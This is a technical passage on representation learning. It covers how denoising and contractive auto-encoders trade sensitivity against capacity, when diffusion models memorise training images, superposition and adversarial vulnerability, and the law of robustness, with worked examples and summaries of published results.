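r(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2n)).

It is a weighted average of the training examples xᵢ, with more weight on those closer to the input.

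Suppose the only training examples are −1 and +1. The weight of +1 is then e^(2x/n) times the weight of −1. The weights add up to one, so their difference, which is the reconstruction, is

r(x) = tanh(x/n),

a smooth step from −1 to +1. Its slope is (1 − tanh²(x/n))/n. The table compares it with the best denoiser for a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance as the two points.

| Noise variance n | Reconstruction of x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 | Slope at x = 0 | Slope for the Gaussian |
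|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.00000008 | 10 | 0.91 |

At high noise, the two denoisers are nearly the same. As the noise falls, the Gaussian denoiser approaches copying, while the two-point denoiser becomes almost constant near each data point. This follows from the covariance formula, in which the denoiser's slope is the variance of the clean input given the noisy one, divided by n. For a noisy input near 1 at n = 0.25, the clean input was almost certainly +1, so the variance is only 0.0013 and the slope is 0.005. For a noisy input of 0, both examples are equally likely, so the variance is 1 and the slope is 4.

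Here, the network is almost constant near each training example because it has memorised the two examples, −1 and +1. It maps an input of 0.5 to 0.96, and almost every input to a value close to one of the examples. This is correct if −1 and +1 are the only values that ever occur, but if they are two samples from a continuous distribution, the network has learned nothing about the values in between, even though the training loss is the same.

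The steep middle is unavoidable. To reconstruct both examples, r has to rise by 2 over a distance of 2, so its slope must average 1 between them. In any number of dimensions, a map that reconstructs two training examples exactly must have an average sensitivity of at least 1 along the straight line between them. A regulariser can move this sensitivity away from the examples but cannot remove it.

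### Auto-encoders that store their training examples

Repeatedly feeding the two-point map's output back in as its input soon leads to a training example. Starting from 0.1 with n = 0.25, the sequence runs 0.38, 0.91, 0.999. Each example lies within a thousandth of an attractor, a point to which nearby inputs converge when one applies the map repeatedly. A fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there is below 1 in absolute value.

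Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, found such attractors in auto-encoders trained without noise or any penalty. They trained one network, with ten layers of 1,024 units, on 500 small photographs until the reconstruction error was below 10⁻⁸. All 500 photographs were attractors, and applying the network repeatedly often recovered a photograph even with half of it corrupted. Starting from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, they found no attractors other than the training examples.

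Reconstruction error on new images can miss this kind of memorisation. In a network that stored 2,000 handwritten digits, a single pass could return an unseen digit almost unchanged, but repeatedly feeding the output back in led to a training example. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) reports a more extreme case, in which one pass turned arbitrary images into a training example.

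Larger networks stored more examples. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with 512 units per layer on 100 digits, none of the digits became attractors with one hidden layer, 12 did with six, 49 with sixteen and 99 with thirty-one. A network can fit an example perfectly without making it an attractor. For networks with one hidden layer and a single training example, the researchers proved that infinitely many settings of the weights do this. They also derived the largest eigenvalue that gradient descent reaches from a particular kind of starting point. For two sigmoid units, it was 0.263, well below 1. The proof does not extend to several examples, so for realistic training sets the evidence is experimental.

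An auto-encoder memorises when individual training examples have their own attractors, which contraction alone does not guarantee. The Gaussian denoiser has a slope below 1 everywhere, but applying it repeatedly takes every input to the mean of the data, which need not be a training example. The attractor condition is much weaker than local constancy, since eigenvalues of 0.99 would satisfy it.

### Why diffusion models often generalise

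A diffusion model that minimised its training loss exactly would use the weighted average of training examples at every noise level and generate only copies of them. Yet most trained models produce new images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of face photographs, then generated an image from each, starting from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the results looked like distorted training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either set. They had learned almost the same score from different data, which is stronger evidence of generalisation than similar errors on training and test images.

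Training time explains much of the difference. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small grey-scale faces. The generated images became good after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later, after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 10 million for 32,768. The delay also grew with the training set when every step used all the images, so it does not arise because each image is repeated less often in a larger set.

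Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. The exact minimiser has a smooth part close to the true score and a jagged part that depends on the individual examples, like the steep step between −1 and +1. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so stopping early leaves out most of the jagged part. If the training set is large enough for a given network, the network cannot represent the jagged part and never memorises.

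Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the time until memorisation begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set. They consider it largely resolved why large models do not memorise, although their training sets had at most 16,384 images and they tested only one type of network. They also found that larger networks memorised sooner but produced better images before doing so. Simply limiting model capacity would therefore delay memorisation but reduce image quality.

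Memorisation also depends on the noise level. Dodson and colleagues counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By this measure, 92.2% of samples from a model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were memorised, and none from a model trained on 50,000. When they exchanged the two models' denoisers only at medium noise, with standard deviations from 0.14 to 8.4, the two rates swapped completely. Exchanging them only at lower or higher noise made almost no difference.

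The small-noise result is surprising because the exact minimiser is closest to constant at small noise. In high dimensions, the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it. At small noise, these shells cover so little of the space that a noisy version of a new image almost never falls inside one, so the output depends on the network's inductive biases rather than the training loss. At high noise, many training images are compatible with each noisy input, so the best output is a blend of them. At medium noise, the shells cover the relevant inputs, and the best output is often close to a single training image.

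Dodson and colleagues therefore left out noise levels between 1 and 5 when training on 2,000 pictures of cars, and memorisation fell from 78.8% to 0.7%. Image quality also improved. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 3.72 to 2.35.

Memorisation can also be partial. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) divides the generalising phase of training into an early part that does not depend on the particular sample and a later part that is already biased towards it. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) also found that predictions during generation moved relatively closer to the training data as training went on, without becoming less similar to unseen images. A large training set can still contain isolated images, and *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) links memorisation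 to how densely the data cover the neighbourhood of each point. A condition such as a text prompt can increase the risk because fewer examples are then relevant to the output.

### Signs of memorisation in the Jacobian

As a model memorises, the number of directions in which it can vary its output should fall, since an exact copy allows no variation. *Losing dimensions* (2024) calculates how this happens for the exact minimiser on simple data that vary in only a few directions. The dimensions disappear gradually during generation, and in its late stages the directions in which the data vary most are more vulnerable. The linear example has the opposite order, with regularisation removing the directions of least variance first.

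*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) tracked the Jacobian while a model trained on 4,096 images generated images. Partway through generation, the Jacobian's spectrum changed abruptly, whether or not the final image was a copy. After that point, changes to the intermediate image affected the result much less if the model was reproducing a training image.

*JaRS* (2026) uses the Jacobian to find which parts of an image a model has memorised, such as a watermark on an otherwise new picture. It adds up each row of the denoiser's Jacobian, which gives the change in one output pixel when all the inputs rise by the same small amount. For images that were not memorised, the median sum in one model was 0.97, about what a filter that averages neighbouring pixels would give. The sum should be much lower where the output is a stored pixel that hardly depends on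 the input. If one watermark pixel and one other pixel were chosen at random, the watermark pixel would have the lower sum 99.8% of the time.

A map can be insensitive to its input but highly sensitive to its training set. In the two-point example, moving the training example at +1 to 1.2 shifts the output for nearby inputs by almost 0.2, while moving the input itself has hardly any effect. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) uses this dependence on the training data to distinguish memorisation from generalisation, since models that generalise depend much less on which examples they were trained on.

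## What robustness costs in capacity

How much code capacity a less sensitive encoder loses depends on the precision with which the decoder reads the code. Suppose that Gaussian noise of variance t disturbs each component of the code in the four-axis linear example. An axis of variance v with a kept share s adds a signal of variance sv to the code, because the encoder multiplies it by √s. If the data are Gaussian, the code carries

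½ Σ log₂(1 + sv/t)

bits of information about the input, where the sum runs over the axes. The table gives the bits per axis for t = 0.1, without a penalty and with the encoder penalty of weight 0.4, which leaves shares of 0.95, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

| | v = 4 | v = 1 | v = 0.25 | v = 0.01 | Total bits | Total squared sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.68 | 1.73 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 5.38 | 4 |
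| Encoder penalty | 2.64 | 1.58 | 0.29 | 0 | 4.52 | 1.95 |

The penalty removes just over half of the squared sensitivity but only 16% of the bits. The noise also means that an encoder can't shrink its output to reduce sensitivity without losing information. An encoder that multiplies everything by 0.001 is still very insensitive, but its code carries less than 0.0001 bits, and no decoder can recover the lost information by magnifying the code.

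### Why the price rises

Each successive reduction in sensitivity loses more bits. With the shares that preserve the most bits at each total squared sensitivity, reducing the total from 4 to 3 loses 0.07 bits, from 3 to 2 another 0.70, from 2 to 1 another 1.09, and from 1 to 0 the remaining 3.52. At a total of 1.95, these shares preserve 4.57 bits. The encoder penalty comes within 0.05 bits of that maximum, even though it trades sensitivity against squared error rather than bits.

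The first unit of robustness removes little capacity because it comes from the weakest axis, where noise already drowns most of the signal. After that, the logarithm makes each further unit remove more. When the signal on an axis is much stronger than the noise, halving its squared sensitivity removes about half a bit, whatever the starting level. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 therefore removes about as much capacity as reducing it from 0.5 to 0.25, but adds 0.5 in robustness rather than 0.25.

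For a non-linear encoder, the same calculation applies to a small neighbourhood of an input, where the Jacobian approximates the encoder. If the neighbours vary with variance v in every direction, the code carries ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ²v/t) bits about which neighbour the encoder received, where the σᵢ are the singular values of the Jacobian. The Frobenius norm alone therefore doesn't determine how much information the code carries. With v = 1 and t = 0.1, singular values of 1 and 0.2 give 1.97 bits, while two singular values of 0.72 give about the same norm but 2.63 bits.

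If the neighbours vary only along the uneven encoder's more sensitive direction, as they would on a one-dimensional manifold, that encoder instead carries more information than the even one, 1.73 bits compared with 1.32. Near a manifold, an encoder with a limited norm preserves the most information by concentrating its sensitivity in a few directions, which fits the steep spectra that Rifai and colleagues measured.

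The local formula doesn't count distinctions between distant inputs. A code can be almost constant around each of two training examples and still distinguish them, which provides one bit of information if they are equally likely. Saturated codes can therefore be insensitive to small input changes without losing many bits overall.

### Variational auto-encoders

A variational auto-encoder (VAE) has noise in the code during training. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean code f(x) and a variance for the noise around it, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random draw. A β-VAE adds a penalty of weight β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the noisy code and a fixed standard Gaussian. For one code component with mean μ and noise variance τ, this divergence is

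½(μ² + τ − ln τ − 1).

The network could make the noise harmless by enlarging the code or shrinking the noise, but enlarging the code raises the μ² term of the divergence, and shrinking the noise raises the −ln τ term. Averaged over the data, the divergence is at least as large as the information the code carries about the input, so β acts as a penalty weight on that information.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, worked out what this objective does to the decoder. They expanded the reconstruction term to second order around the mean code, averaged over the noise and inserted the best noise covariance. For Gaussian outputs, the network then approximately minimises

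½‖x − g(f(x))‖² + (β/2)‖f(x)‖² + β Σᵢ ½ ln(1 + σᵢ²/β),

where the σᵢ are now the singular values of the decoder's Jacobian at the mean code. The last sum has the form of the bit formula, in natural logarithms and with β in the place of t/v. The best noise variance along each singular direction is β/(β + σᵢ²). With β = 0.1, this is 0.09 for a singular value of 1, so the code is fairly precise in that direction. For a singular value of 0.1 it is 0.91, close to the variance of the standard Gaussian, and the direction carries only about 0.07 bits.

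The approximation is exact for linear networks, so the four-axis example can be solved by hand. The share of an axis is max(0, 1 − β/v), and β = 0.2 gives the same shares as before: 0.95, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The encoder and decoder weights differ from those of the tied network, but their products are the same. Each axis that the VAE keeps carries ½ log₂(v/β) bits, for a total of 3.48. The expected squared error, including the effect of the noise, is 0.2 on each of these axes and 0.61 overall. According to rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that covers lossy compression, no code can achieve that error with less information.

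Kumar and Poole found that the approximate objective stayed close to the original on MNIST over a wide range of β, and was closest for small values. They also trained a network on photographs of faces, using a version of the approximate objective that needs less computation, and it generated images of similar quality to those of a β-VAE. When every singular value of the decoder's Jacobian is well below √β, the last term reduces to half the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm. Earlier researchers had added that penalty to auto-encoders simply to make the decoder smooth.

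If the noise is independent across code components, as in most VAEs, the objective also encourages the components to change the decoder's output in perpendicular directions. This removes some of the freedom to rotate the code. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* (2021) adds a penalty on the absolute values of the decoder's derivatives, which encourages many of them to be zero.

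These penalties act on the decoder's Jacobian, not the encoder's. A VAE limits the size of the code and makes it noisy, but its objective doesn't directly prevent the mean code from changing abruptly between similar inputs.

### Variance spectra in brains and networks

Smoothness also limits how evenly a code can spread its variance over many dimensions. In work presented at the École normale supérieure in Paris, researchers recorded more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while showing them thousands of natural images. When they ranked the principal components of the responses by variance, the variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n. This power law persisted after the researchers removed correlations between pixels in the images, so those correlations didn't explain it.

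They also proved that if the responses form a set of dimension d, the variances must fall at least about as fast as n^(−(1 + 2/d)). A rough argument shows why. Suppose the stimuli vary in d ways and the nth component has variance n^(−α). The components are uncorrelated, so later ones must oscillate faster across the stimuli. There are about kᵈ independent patterns with up to k oscillations in each direction, so the nth component oscillates about n^(1/d) times, and its squared slope is about n^(−α) × n^(2/d). The squared norm of the code's Jacobian is the sum of these squared slopes over all components, which is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d.

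The limit on the exponent is 3 for stimuli that vary in one way, such as the angle of a grating. It is 1.25 for stimuli that vary in eight ways (d = 8), and close to 1 for natural images, which vary in very many ways. The researchers found exponents close to these limits for stimulus sets of different dimensions. If so, the mouse code spreads its variance over about as many dimensions as it can without becoming infinitely sensitive to small changes.

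Later analyses disagree about the exact law. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) used new statistical methods for noisy recordings and found that two power laws fit better than one, with the later components falling off faster. That would make the code substantially lower-dimensional and smoother than the limit requires. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed the original recordings with a non-linear method and estimated about 150 dimensions, which still supports a high-dimensional code. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions.

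If brains balance capacity against smoothness in this way, the spectrum might also measure the quality of an artificial network's code. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to 1 in the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys, although from only 166 neurons, and more robust networks matched the monkeys' spectrum better. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* found that networks with more effective dimensions predicted brain responses better. This was especially true in high-level visual areas but did not hold in monkey V1, so the best dimensionality may differ between areas. Both studies judged networks by their resemblance to brains, so they are only weak evidence that a particular exponent makes a code more useful for other tasks.

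### Superposition and adversarial attacks

Counting dimensions can underestimate what a code stores. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, one number can store two features that never occur together, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. A decoder needs a nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, to separate them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) includes the decoder in its definition of superposition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder of a given kind can recover each feature to within a set tolerance.

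Most research on superposition and robustness uses a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, which is an auto-encoder with tied weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) uses a version in which a weight matrix W compresses 100 features into 20 numbers, and a layer of ReLUs reconstructs the features. The network can store more than 20 features if they are sparse, meaning that only a few are active in any one input.

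Overlap makes the reconstruction more sensitive. If all 100 directions have length 1 and spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, the squared inner products of one direction with the full set, itself included, add up to 100/20 = 5. An input change of length ε can then move one feature's value, before the ReLU, by up to √5 ε ≈ 2.2ε, compared with at most ε without overlap. Ordinary inputs rarely activate the combination of features that causes the largest change, but an attacker can choose that combination to make an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to cause an error.

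Gorton and Lewis varied the sparsity of the features and found that models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to such attacks, though vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs, as in the example with positive and negative values. They then used adversarial training, in which half of the loss came from attacked inputs, and found less superposition afterwards. For a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only indirectly. They trained sparse auto-encoders, which reconstruct another network's activations from a few active code components, and found that these reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers better.

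The measure of superposition in the toy model is the squared Frobenius norm of W divided by 20. The Jacobian of this encoder is W, so the measure is also the encoder's squared sensitivity per code component. Training that shrinks the weights lowers this measure even if the network stores as many features as before.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) therefore also counted the features with near-zero weights. He made 30 of the 100 features strong and the other 70 weak, with a thirtieth of the amplitude. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept every feature at the two highest levels. The result resembles the linear example, where the encoder penalty cuts off the low-variance axes. It isn't surprising, though, because the attacks were at least about five times as large as an active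 weak feature and could erase it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted which attacks would work best on a linear network that compresses evidence for k classes into fewer than k numbers. They derived the most damaging small input change from the overlaps between the class directions. Attacks that an optimiser found independently had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction. When the network used k numbers, one per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

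In image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, the overlaps also predicted how attacks affected the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.89 with a two-number layer and 0.16 with a ten-number layer. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimension of the code from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. A penalty that simplifies the code can therefore increase the interference that attacks exploit. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they don't show that it is necessary.

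Robustness doesn't always reduce the number of features a layer effectively uses. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated this number with sparse auto-encoders. They computed each feature's share of the total activation, then took the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four equally active features count as four, and rarely active features add little.

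Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features in networks that distinguished two classes and cut it by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network gains defensive features if it has spare capacity and otherwise has to lose some features. The toy models of Gorton and Lewis have no spare capacity, with 100 features for 20 hidden units, so the two sets of results are compatible.

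### The best size of a representation

Losing code capacity can help when a later predictor has few labelled examples. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analysed this in a two-stage model in *Optimal Representation Size*. The first stage uses PCA on unlabelled data to find m directions, and the second fits a linear regression to a separate labelled data set, using only those directions.

Keeping only a small number of directions, m, may discard some that the task needs. A large m makes the regression unstable because more coefficients must be estimated from the same labels. With N labelled examples and m below N, the resulting error is proportional to m/(N − m). For N = 100, this factor is 0.11 with 10 directions, 1 with 50 and 9 with 90.

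The best m depends on how much unlabelled and labelled data there is. If unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce, strong compression works best, provided the task depends on the main directions of the data. If both are scarce, PCA can't find the right directions, so it is safer to keep nearly all directions. If labels are plentiful, the regression can estimate all the coefficients, and compression helps little. Compression is useful in more cases when the labels are noisier.

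Linear auto-encoders with bottlenecks of different widths closely followed these predictions. Non-linear ones departed from them when unlabelled data were scarce, which is when auto-encoders tend to memorise their training examples. Njaradi and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints from different stages of training. They reduced the models' internal representations with PCA and trained a linear classifier to recognise the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labelled sentences, stronger compression worked better for models that had trained longer. With only about 100, the best size for the reduced representation was large again, which they attribute to a weak match between the task and the main directions of the representation.

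### Why a smooth fit needs more parameters

Robustness has the opposite effect on model capacity. A less sensitive code distinguishes fewer inputs, but a less sensitive function that fits the same noisy data needs more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved this using the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function magnifies the distance between any two inputs. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n examples with d-dimensional inputs and noisy labels, and that its training error is clearly below the noise level. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least

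√(nd/p).

A model needs roughly n parameters to fit the labels of n examples, and at that size its Lipschitz constant is at least about √d, where d is the input dimension. Reducing this lower bound to about 1 takes nd parameters. For 60,000 examples with 784 dimensions, the bound is 28 with 60,000 parameters and 1 with 47 million. Halving the bound takes four times as many parameters.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. It assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that such a function stays within about L/√d of its average for almost all inputs, as is typical in high-dimensional spaces. To fit random labels of −1 and +1, the function has to be far from its average on many of the examples. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of limited size can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different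 functions, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is therefore tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound on L.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is essentially the best possible. Their example is a function with a smooth bump of the right height at each of the n training examples and zero elsewhere. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, so the function needs n(d + 1) in total. It memorises every label, so the theorem doesn't imply that a large, smooth model has learned anything general.

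The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary auto-encoders either. Their target is the input itself, without label noise, and the identity function fits it perfectly with a Lipschitz constant of 1, however many examples there are. The theorem becomes relevant when a classifier or regression model trained on the code has to fit noisy labels.

### Conditions and objections

The theorem requires parameters of limited size, and Bubeck and Sellke prove that it can fail without this condition for networks with three or more layers. It also requires label noise and a model that fits part of that noise, so it doesn't apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise. A small network that copies the behaviour of a large trained one is still subject to nearly the same bound.

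The trade-off between smoothness and network size also depends on how smoothness is measured. The Lipschitz constant measures the worst case over all inputs, whereas a function can fit noisy labels and still have an extremely small average squared gradient. A contractive penalty averages over the training examples, so a small network may achieve a low penalty without a low Lipschitz constant. For two-layer networks, there is no trade-off with size when smoothness is measured by the Barron norm.

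Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with published experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of 784, the law predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. By the same reasoning, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs. Robust networks for ImageNet had at most about a billion at the time. They call this comparison highly speculative. Nobody knows the right effective dimension, the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images instead of the Lipschitz constant, and the attacks limited the change to each pixel rather than the overall distance.

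Later work relaxes some of the law's conditions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) connects the law to accuracy on new inputs under attack and cites an extension from squared error to common classification losses. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption of isoperimetry and proves a weaker bound of about √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region. Without the factor d, this bound does not rule out a smooth fit with about n parameters.

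They also proved that, for some sets of n examples in d dimensions, the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits the data must be at least about n^(1/d), whatever the size of the model. If 10,000 examples fill a unit square, neighbours are about 0.01 apart, and a function that fits their different noisy labels needs slopes of around 100. In 20 dimensions, the bound for a million examples is only about 2. Extra parameters can therefore make the fitted function smoother only while the examples are far enough apart.

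## Which changes a representation should ignore

A regularised auto-encoder stays sensitive to directions in which the data vary a lot and becomes insensitive to those in which they vary little. A later task may need the small variations and not the large ones. For example, a hairline fracture changes a few pixels of an X-ray, while the patient's position changes most of them. The auto-encoder's objective doesn't include the task, so training can't select the variations that the task needs.

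Suppose the label in the four-axis linear example depends only on the sign of the component along the weakest axis, which has variance 0.01. A classifier could read the label from that component of the raw input. With the encoder penalty at L = 0.4, the network discards that component, so any classifier that uses the code is right only half the time. The code still keeps a share of 0.95 of the axis with variance 4, which doesn't affect the label. The network keeps some of the weakest axis only if L is below 0.02. At L = 0.01, it keeps half of that axis but at least 98% of the other three, so the penalty hardly regularises.

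The reconstruction penalty at n = 0.2 shrinks the weakest axis without removing it, so a classifier could magnify it again if the code had no noise. But with noise of variance 0.1 in each code component, the best guess is right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% without a penalty.

Rescaling the inputs so that every axis has variance 1 would preserve the label in this example. But it would also preserve an axis that contained only measurement noise, because variance alone doesn't show whether a direction matters.

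### Separating factors instead of discarding them

In their review, Bengio and colleagues distinguish invariant features, which lose their sensitivity to some changes, from features that disentangle the factors of variation, so that different factors affect different parts of the code. In a video of people, the factors might include each person's identity, their action and the camera angle. A system that identifies people should ignore the action, but one that recognises actions should ignore identity instead, so a code used for both tasks has to keep both factors. Since designers seldom know which factors later tasks will need, Bengio and colleagues recommend separating as many as possible while "discarding as little information about the data as is practical".

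If the code has to be smaller, "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives" suggests first pruning the local directions of variation that are least represented in the training data. The contractive penalty removes directions in roughly this order. This can discard the information needed to predict a label if the label depends on the direction in which the data vary least.

One reply is that variation a task doesn't need still takes up code capacity. In the unpenalised four-axis code, the strongest axis accounted for half the bits, although it is irrelevant to this label. Unneeded variation also makes learning from a few labels harder, as in the regression that Njaradi and colleagues analysed.

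Giving each factor its own code component makes it easier to learn a classifier from labels, but it doesn't reduce the capacity the code needs. With separate components, the classifier can ignore an irrelevant factor by setting one weight to zero, which a sparsity penalty on the weights encourages. If every component mixes several factors, the classifier needs a precise combination of weights to cancel one of them.

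Separating factors also requires some assumption beyond the data. If two factors are independent Gaussians of equal variance, rotating them gives two other independent Gaussians, and nothing in the data shows which pair is the real one.

### Ignoring the directions that the code preserves

The manifold tangent classifier ignores the very directions that the contractive code preserves. Rifai and colleagues trained it in three steps:

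1. Train a stack of contractive layers without labels.
2. At each training example, compute the Jacobian of the top code and store the input directions to which the code responds most. They used 15 for MNIST.
3. Add an output layer and train the whole network on the labels, with an extra penalty on its sensitivity along the stored directions.

The penalty at an example x is

Σᵤ ‖J_o(x) u‖²,

where J_o is the Jacobian of the classifier's output with respect to the input and u runs over the stored directions. It leaves the classifier free to respond to all the other directions, including those that lead from one class to another.

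The table gives test errors on MNIST for the same pre-trained networks with and without the penalty. The networks in the first four rows had one hidden layer, and those in the last row had two.

| Labelled digits | Contractive pre-training only | With the tangent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.47% | 12.03% |
| 600 | 6.3% | 5.13% |
| 1,000 | 4.77% | 3.64% |
| 3,000 | 3.22% | 2.57% |
| Full training set | 1.04% | 0.81% |

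The 0.81% error was a 2011 record for methods without built-in knowledge about images, down from 0.95%. On the full training set, the penalty prevented only 23 mistakes among 10,000 test digits, but it reduced errors at every number of labels tested.

Rifai and colleagues also used the tangents in a nearest-neighbour classifier. Before measuring the distance between two examples, they moved each along its own tangents to the point where the two were closest. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.7% on MNIST, from 25.4% to 26.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.2% to 71.0% on the forest-cover data. Ignoring changes along the tangents therefore helped on all three datasets, whereas measuring distances between contractive codes had improved on raw inputs only for MNIST.

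The method assumes that moving along the manifold doesn't change the class. Rifai and colleagues found this true of most tangents, but not all. For a task such as locating the digit in the image, the same penalty would remove the information the classifier needs. Rifai and colleagues also used validation data to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of tangents, so how much the classifier ignored depended partly on the labels.

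### Ignoring too much

A classifier is excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the input changes in a way that alters the true label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and can run backwards without error. On ImageNet, 1,000 of the outputs served as class scores, and the rest, which they call nuisance variables, played no part in the classification.

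Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores of one photograph with the nuisance variables of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a standard network. Its first guess was wrong on 29.5% of validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. They also used gradient descent to find similar pictures for ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

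The invertible network can put unneeded variation into nuisance variables, but its code is as large as the image. The nuisance variables also contained information about the class. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual cross-entropy loss, which trains the scores to predict the label but not to use all the evidence. If every fire engine in the training set is red and carries a ladder, the loss does not push a network that relies on the colour to use the ladder as well.

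As a remedy, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and trained the network to prevent it from succeeding. This forces class information into the scores. They proved that the scores keep all the information about the label even when the data change, if the nuisance variables contain none. The proof assumes that the change doesn't make the nuisance variables informative about the label, either alone or in combination with the scores.

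Training for robustness can make a classifier more invariant than it should be. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested an MNIST classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images if each pixel's brightness changed by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. In 88% of cases, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the edited images, because the guarantee preserved answers that the edits had made wrong.

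An automatic method changed people's reading less often, in 37 of 100 images at the same limit. On those images, an ordinary network agreed with the new reading 51% of the time, and a network with a strong defence against pixel changes agreed 8% of the time. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between pixel distance and meaning. Moving a 3 sideways changes many pixels but leaves it a 3, whereas changing 20 well-chosen pixels can turn it into a 5. A network that resists only small changes may still fail on the shifted 3, and one that resists all changes up to a larger distance has to ignore the strokes that turn the 3 into a 5. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the problem, but it would also give a perfect nearest-neighbour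 classifier, so finding one is as hard as the classification task itself.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST contains few images that fall between two digits. MNIST images also have features that predict the label and remain detectable under heavy noise, but don't define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8.

The Frobenius norm in the contractive penalty has the same weakness as pixel distance, since it gives equal weight to equally large changes in any direction. The reconstruction loss partly offsets this, because the decoder has to redraw the strokes. But a stroke's weight in that loss depends on the number of pixels involved, not on its effect on the label.

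### Choosing the ignored changes through augmentations

Joint-embedding methods let the designer choose which changes the code should ignore. They make several views of each example using augmentations, such as cropping, blurring or recolouring an image, and train the encoder to give all the views similar codes. There is no decoder, so the encoder doesn't need to keep details that differ between views.

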